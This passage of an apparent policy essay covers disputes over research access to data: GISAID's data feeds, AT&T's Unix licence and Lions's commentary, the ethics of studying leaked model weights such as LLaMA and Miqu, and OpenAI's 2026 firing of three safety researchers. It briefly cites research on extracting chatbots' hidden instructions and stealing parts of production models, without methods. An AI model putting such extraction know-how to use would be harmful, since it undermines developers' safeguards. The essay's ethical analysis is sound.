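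A more lasting dispute concerned the data feeds that gave a few groups bulk data for public tools that track variants. GISAID (2026) described one case in a letter to a feed's recipient, which it published with the names removed. After hearing that its data had reached people without accounts, GISAID traced the data to the recipient's feed through unique marks it had added there. Access logs then showed people using the feed from many places, and staff at a university laboratory had the recipient's password. GISAID stopped the feed at once, and about a year later it demanded that everyone involved delete the data. This is only GISAID's account, but it is a rare example of a data holder using hidden marks to trace shared research data and then acting on the result.

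GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) alleges that a developer who had promised to show only summaries let anonymous users download details of more than 17 million viruses.

On 1 October 2025, GISAID stopped updating its data feed for Nextstrain, a widely used tool that maps how viruses evolve. GISAID said that its resources were limited and that few people downloaded the data packages Nextstrain prepared. Bedford and Neher (2025) reply in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses* that those packages were a by-product and that the feed's main purpose was to keep Nextstrain's public maps current. GISAID offered to run the analysis itself, but Bedford and Neher declined, partly because they constantly change their methods and partly because they wanted to keep their work separate from GISAID's.

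By February 2026 they had concluded that the feed would probably not return. GISAID points out that people who lost feeds could still use the database through ordinary accounts, but these work poorly for a tool that needs all the data every day. Nextstrain now relies on open archives, which lack recent data from many of the countries that submit mainly to GISAID.

Some of Nextstrain's team have helped to build an alternative to GISAID called Pathoplexus. Submitters can release a sequence openly at once, or let health agencies use it immediately while generally barring others from publishing on it for up to a year. The second option protects scientists' credit without permanently restricting the data. Think Global Health has called for governments to go further and create a database under the World Health Organization, so that no unaccountable body can cut off access during a pandemic. Both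 plans depend on persuading countries that trusted GISAID's stricter terms to take part.

### Unix and the photocopied commentary

AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, developed the Unix operating system around 1970. A 1956 antitrust settlement kept AT&T out of the computer business, so it had little to lose by giving universities Unix's source code, the text that programmers write and can change. Universities paid no royalties, only a $150 administrative fee, according to Bell Labs' *Old licenses and prices*. In return, they agreed to use Unix only for education and research, and to disclose the code and its "methods and concepts" only to staff and students who needed them. That clause worried some university lawyers because Unix's creators had already published the concepts in a journal.

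In 1977 John Lions, who taught at the University of New South Wales, produced a commentary on the sixth edition of Unix, together with the source code. Dennis Ritchie, one of Unix's creators, believed the licence allowed this. But AT&T had begun to worry about its trade secrets, and its manufacturing company, Western Electric, insisted that only licence holders could see the book. From the seventh edition, released in 1979, the licence forbade teaching from the code.

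AT&T could keep the commentary out of bookshops, but it could not recall the photocopies that students and programmers made, often from copies of copies that were barely legible. Publishers Weekly (1999) quotes an unverifiable claim that the book became "the most pirated book in history". In *Lion's Commentary on UNIX 6th Edition*, the programmer Erik Fair (1997) recalls still using a photocopy from 1981 when the book went on legal sale.

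Ritchie asked each successive owner of Unix to allow publication of its source code. The Santa Cruz Operation agreed in 1996, about 17 years after the seventh edition, but its licence limited the code to educational use. In 2002 another owner, Caldera, licensed the code of the first seven editions more widely. The three later editions only became available to researchers in 2017, when the companies holding the rights promised not to enforce their copyright against non-commercial use, as Spinellis explains in *The 1980s Research Unix Editions Are Now Available for Study*.

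By then academics had long since found substitutes. Andrew Tanenbaum, a computer scientist in Amsterdam, wrote Minix, a small operating system, so that students would have code they could read. He released it in 1987, and Linus Torvalds was using it when he began writing Linux in 1991. AT&T's restrictions thus helped create a competitor that now runs most of the world's servers.

### How access came back

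| Case | Harm | Holder's response | How long it lasted | What restored access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, 2006 | Strangers could identify users | Withdrew the log and dismissed staff | Permanently | Old copies, and less detailed logs from others |
| Facebook, 2018 | A consultancy obtained data without people's consent | Restricted its interfaces | Partly still in force | An academic body, hosted access and then EU law |
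| GISAID accounts, 2023 | Alleged misuse of contributors' data | Suspended accounts | Briefly | GISAID changed its mind |
| GISAID feeds, 2025 | In some cases, alleged sharing with unregistered people | Ended the feeds | Nextstrain's was still off in February 2026 | Open archives, in part |
| Unix, 1979 | Possible loss of trade secrets | Banned teaching from the code | About 17 years for Lions's book | A later owner's consent, and substitutes |

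GISAID restored some virologists' accounts, but other researchers mostly ended up with less detailed data, hosted access or a replacement that somebody else had built, instead of what they had lost. The length of the restrictions had little to do with the harm. The ban on Lions's book lasted far longer than UK Biobank's closure over medical records, although photocopies of the book harmed nobody.

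Commercial value explains more of these decisions about access than breaches do. AT&T released its old source code once it was worth little, while search companies still protect logs that would help their rivals. X ended free access to its data without any breach. GISAID is an exception, because it is a nonprofit that restricts data to keep its contributors' trust.

Unix is the closest of the four to model weights. Both are expensive products that a company might sell, whereas search logs and Facebook profiles are records about people. A university with the source code could run and alter Unix on its own computers, as it can with a model's weights. AT&T also relied on a research licence, much as labs do under gated release. If labs behave as AT&T did, they will tighten their terms as their models become more valuable, whether or not any have leaked, and loosen them once the models are obsolete.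 That could happen much faster than it did with Unix, since open models now catch up within months.

The comparison with Unix is weaker on safety. The Unix code was more useful to competitors than weights are, because people could learn from it by reading it. But a stolen copy did not enable anyone to break into a company's network, so AT&T lacked the safety reason to restrict access that a lab has when its model can do this.

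## What researchers and labs owe each other, and whether a leaked model may be studied

Many programmers learned from unlicensed photocopies of John Lions's commentary on Unix, and few people now hold it against them. A researcher who downloads a leaked AI model is in a similar position. Studying the model is defensible if its weights are already public, it isn't dangerous and the research question can't be answered with an authorised model. The last condition is hard to meet now that there are so many good open models.

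### Findings, promises and harm

In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described the norms of science, including one he called "communism", under which findings belong to the whole scientific community. Discoverers get credit for their findings but may not keep them secret. By that standard, a company that publishes claims about a model should let other scientists check them. But model weights are a product as much as a finding, and scientists already accept that some of the material behind a finding, such as patients' records, stays confidential.

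A researcher who accepts a licence to get a model promises to follow its terms, and has a duty to keep that promise even if a court wouldn't enforce the licence. Someone who finds the same model on 4chan hasn't made that promise, but they still have a duty to avoid harm they can foresee.

These duties can conflict. Suppose an approved user of AlphaFold 3 publishes a surprising result, and a colleague at another university asks for the weights to check it. Under Merton's norm, the user should send them, but the licence forbids it. The user can usually satisfy both by publishing the code and data. The colleague can then request the weights from Google and repeat the work.

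### The case for studying leaked weights

The argument has four premises:

1. The weights are already public, so the researcher discloses nothing.
2. Studying them does no further harm.
3. The public gains from the results.
4. The researcher couldn't get the same results from a model they have permission to use.

Researchers in other fields have debated for years whether leaked material may be studied. Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin*, examined 28 works on stolen, leaked or accidentally exposed material, such as password lists and diplomatic cables. They rejected the argument that any use of data is acceptable once it is public, because a researcher can still do something new and harmful with it. They also rejected the argument that using a dataset is acceptable because someone else has already published a paper using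 it.

It also matters whether the researcher makes the material easier to get. Joseph Bonneau, who studied leaked passwords, took care not to release any user data that wasn't already public. By the same standard, a researcher may download a leaked model but shouldn't post a tidier copy of it with the paper.

The claim that studying a leak does no further harm is stronger for weights than for most leaked data, because password lists and private messages expose people, while a leaked model mainly costs a company money. Thomas and colleagues note that ethics boards generally consider harm only to people or the environment. EPFL's *Can responsible research be done with hacked data?* reports that the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena consider research on hacked data unethical by default. But their main reasons are the privacy and consent of the people in the data, which apply to a model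 only to the extent that it has memorised personal information.

Leaked malware is a closer comparison, because it is also a tool that people can misuse. In 2016, someone released the source code of Mirai, a program for hijacking devices, and many new versions appeared. Security researchers study code like this to build defences. One team analysed 151 pieces of malware and shared its measurements but not the code. AI researchers could similarly publish their results without the model's weights.

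The public can gain from research on model weights regardless of how researchers obtained them. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 13 models, including three sizes of the original LLaMA, for passages from a collection of books that Meta had used in training. The results bear on whether a model contains copies of the books, a question on which courts have disagreed.

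*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined Miqu's weights to check where the model came from. The test compares two sets of weights and calculates the probability that they would be at least this similar if their developers had trained them separately. That probability was above 0.5 when Llama 2 was compared with each of two unrelated models, but about 2 × 10^−308 when it was compared with Miqu, which confirmed what Mistral's chief executive had said about Miqu's origin.

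That experiment required Miqu itself, but many others can be done without a leaked model. In 2015, hackers published the database of Patreon, a crowdfunding site. Two researchers who were already studying the site decided not to use the leaked data. They wrote that "we want this data but we don't need it", since they could collect most of it from public pages.

Waldek, Ballsun-Stanton and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Conundrums*, reached the opposite conclusion about data hacked from two websites used by far-right extremists. One site had closed and the other had begun blocking automated collection, so the researchers could not get equivalent data elsewhere. Their university's ethics committee approved the project.

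### Rewards, fairness and future sharing

Critics object that studying a leaked model rewards whoever leaked it. Thomas and colleagues list this among the possible harms of such research, since the reward may encourage people to obtain more data illicitly. The effect is probably small for AI models, because most of the excitement about LLaMA and Miqu came from hobbyists, and a paper published a year later adds little to a leaker's fame.

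The unfairness to honest researchers is a more serious problem. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) used a copy of LLaMA obtained through a link that Meta emailed, under a promise to use it only for research, while others simply used the torrent. Once a model has leaked widely, the lab can largely fix this by quickly approving every academic who applies.

Critics also worry that labs will share less if academics use leaked models. In *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion on Hugging Face, one user asked the site to remove Miqu, arguing that leaving it up would set "a dangerous precedent" and discourage companies from contributing. Another replied that Llama 2 would not exist without the LLaMA leak. Neither offered evidence, and the labs whose models leaked mostly kept sharing.

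The risk of deterring labs still matters when a study gains little from using the leaked copy. Suppose a lab's programme supports 200 projects a year, and one more paper on a leaked model raises the chance that the lab cancels the programme for a year by 0.5 percentage points. Other researchers then lose one project on average, which is about as much as the paper contributes. The real effect of one paper is unknown and probably much smaller. But if an authorised model would have worked just as well, using the leaked copy adds almost nothing, so even a tiny risk isn't worth taking.

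### How papers describe their copies of LLaMA

Many papers used copies of LLaMA that other people had posted on Hugging Face. *Benchmarking quantized LLaMa-based models on the Brazilian Secondary School Exam* (2023) describes its models as "made available by users" who had compressed them. *QPruner* (2024) and *AutoMixQ* (2024) both link to the same unofficial copy. Its history, recorded in *decapoda-research-llama-7B-hf* (baffo32, 2023), begins on 5 March 2023, two or three days after the torrent appeared. *Mosaic* (2025) and *Heterogeneous Structured Pruning Under Resource Constraints for Hardware-Efficient Large Language Models* (2026) name a different copy, *huggyllama/llama-7b*.

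These links don't show that the researchers lacked permission. The huggyllama copy is meant for people whom Meta had already approved. Under a similar but more specific notice in AlphaNeural's *LLaMA Model Card*, users should have filled in Meta's form and then lost their copy or had trouble converting it. Some researchers surely met these conditions, but readers can't tell which ones from a link alone. The watermarking team removed any doubt with one sentence about Meta's email.

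In January 2026, *PDR* (2026) listed LLaMA among its "open-weights models" and stated that it had used them all within their licence terms. That may well be true, but the label doesn't show that Meta offered the first LLaMA only to approved applicants.

Recording the source also matters for accuracy. The upload history of the copy that *QPruner* used shows that on 8 March 2023 someone deleted an earlier version as an "unreliable conversion". Anyone who downloaded it in the first three days may have tested a faulty model. Miqu was a compressed copy, so a weakness in it may not have been in Mistral's original.

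### What ethics boards and conferences ask for

Ethics boards have had little involvement in this kind of research. Of the 28 works that Thomas and colleagues examined, 24 did not mention a board. Two had approval, but only because they also included surveys or other work with human participants, and two had exemptions. A board might also exempt a study of leaked weights because it has no human subjects. Thomas and colleagues think boards should ask whether the research could hurt anyone rather than whether it has human subjects.

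There is also little formal guidance. Waldek and colleagues found that Australia's national statement on research ethics doesn't mention hacked data. They recommend six criteria from Ienca and Vayena: the balance of risks and benefits, whether the data is unique, consent, a record of where the data came from, privacy, and approval by an ethics board. At least one British university, the University of Wolverhampton, has written its own guidance, *Toward Ethical Research Using Datasets of Illicit Origin*, based on the work of Thomas and colleagues.

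Thomas and colleagues wanted conferences and journals to require an ethics section in every paper that uses illicit data. In 2025, USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, began requiring all papers to discuss ethics. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has authors state on a checklist whether they credited the owners of any models they used and respected the licences. Authors may answer no if they justify it. Neither rule bans leaked models, but reviewers would learn from an honest answer where the weights came from.

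### If the developer later releases the model

An official release removes most of the objections to further study of a leaked model. If the recorded dates are right, Stability AI published Stable Diffusion five days after it leaked. A researcher who had started with the leaked copy could have repeated the experiments on the official one before publishing, with little loss to anyone.

LLaMA is less straightforward because Meta followed it with a different model. *Llama 2* (2023) announced weights for research and commercial use, so most researchers no longer needed the first LLaMA. Some still had a good reason to use it. *Mosaic*, which tests a way of shrinking models, gives results for the smallest LLaMA because earlier papers had used it, and a comparison on a newer model would have meant repeating all of those papers' experiments.

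### If a fellow academic leaked it

Suppose a researcher gets a model from a friend at another university who promised the lab not to share it. The main argument for studying leaked weights doesn't apply here, because these weights are not public. Accepting the copy also helps to spread it. The researcher should ask the lab for access instead.

If the friend posts the model online, other academics can at least argue that it is public. But the worry about future sharing is most justified in this case, because the lab would have good reason to trust academics less. They should therefore ask the lab for permission before using the model. The lab might agree. Meta went on approving researchers after LLaMA leaked, and OpenAI even gave permission in advance for the attempts to extract parts of its models described in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*.

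### If an intruder stole it

Research on a leaked model is hardest to defend when the model was stolen, especially if it is good at hacking. Each university that holds a copy is another place it can be stolen from, so the research can do further harm even if nobody misuses the results.

Academics might reply that criminals already have the model and that defenders need to understand it. Thomas and colleagues accept this kind of argument if the research prevents more harm than it causes. But the lab and government institutes can test the original, so an academic would have to show why those tests are not enough, for example with evidence that the lab had hidden a serious danger. Journalists and researchers used the Panama Papers, which were leaked from a law firm, partly because the files revealed crimes.

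Even then, the researcher doesn't need a personal copy. Distributed Denial of Secrets, a group that archives leaked material, gives the full data from one of the far-right sites only to journalists and researchers whose identities it has verified. A trusted institution could likewise hold a stolen model and run other people's experiments on it.

Researchers must also avoid causing the leak they study. *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?* (2024) examined how people extract the hidden instructions in customised chatbots. It published only instructions that had already leaked, and the team deleted those it had extracted.

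### What labs owe in return

Labs that expect academics to keep promises should not use those promises to suppress results. Medical researchers learned this from cases like that of Betty Dong at the University of California, San Francisco, who found that cheaper versions of a thyroid drug worked as well as the sponsor's brand. Her contract required the sponsor's consent to publish, and she withdrew the accepted paper in 1995. It appeared only in 1997. Leading medical journals now tell authors not to sign agreements that let a sponsor interfere with publication. Contracts between universities and drug companies still commonly give the sponsor a month or two to look for confidential or patentable information.

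AI labs vary widely in how much control they have over what outside researchers publish, and the terms can differ even within one lab. Anthropic can veto SecureBio's reports but not METR's. A lab may reasonably remove a password, or delay a paper while it fixes a flaw, as long as readers can see that something is missing. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* is a good example. OpenAI asked the team not to publish the sizes of its GPT-3.5 Turbo models, and the paper notes the request beside the gaps in its results. But the team could attack only models whose owners had given permission, so companies still influenced what it studied.

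Academics who write papers with a lab's staff may face pressure that isn't in any contract. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was considered appropriate to publish. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in September 2025, complained in a farewell message of tension between rigorous analysis and promoting the company, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026). These are the views of two people who chose to leave, though both had seen the publication process from inside.

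Labs should also choose applicants fairly, by publishing their criteria and giving reasons for refusals. If more people qualify than a lab can support, it could choose among them by lottery, which would help good researchers its staff have never heard of. The lab should then keep the model available until each project ends, except in an emergency. OpenAI gave three days' notice before shutting down Codex, which was far too little for a doctoral student halfway through an experiment.

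Labs and researchers should both disclose funding, including free credits. A reader of a favourable paper about Claude should know if Anthropic paid for the queries. Thomas and colleagues add that researchers should cite the terms under which they received data, and that the supplier should publish those terms.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute over information about its models' design, not their weights. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, the company had been looking for the source of a September article about Astra, whose design reportedly makes its reasoning harder for people to follow. It suspected the three of giving design details to an outside researcher. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers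 their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes how security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages to disappear.

In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI accused the three researchers of violating "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied firing them for raising safety concerns. It also alleged a breach of trust beyond what they had described publicly, but gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

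The researchers dispute this. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave was "the way I communicated with METR", and that the company put nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI objected to too much contact with outside safety groups. In a letter to OpenAI, quoted in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the researchers say Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. All three deny being the source of the leak, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

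Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the evidence. Both accounts may be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a real rule more harshly against people who annoy it. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks in 2024. One of those researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner, said the document in question was harmless.

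Whatever happened in this case, an outside investigator depends on staff who speak frankly, but a company can't let each employee decide which trade secrets to reveal. Clear rules would help. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three asked OpenAI to spell out how staff may work with outside groups, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR except in listed categories, such as the design of its models, so they can at least check the list before answering a question.

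Wang feared that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", but OpenAI went ahead with its agreements with outside evaluators in November.
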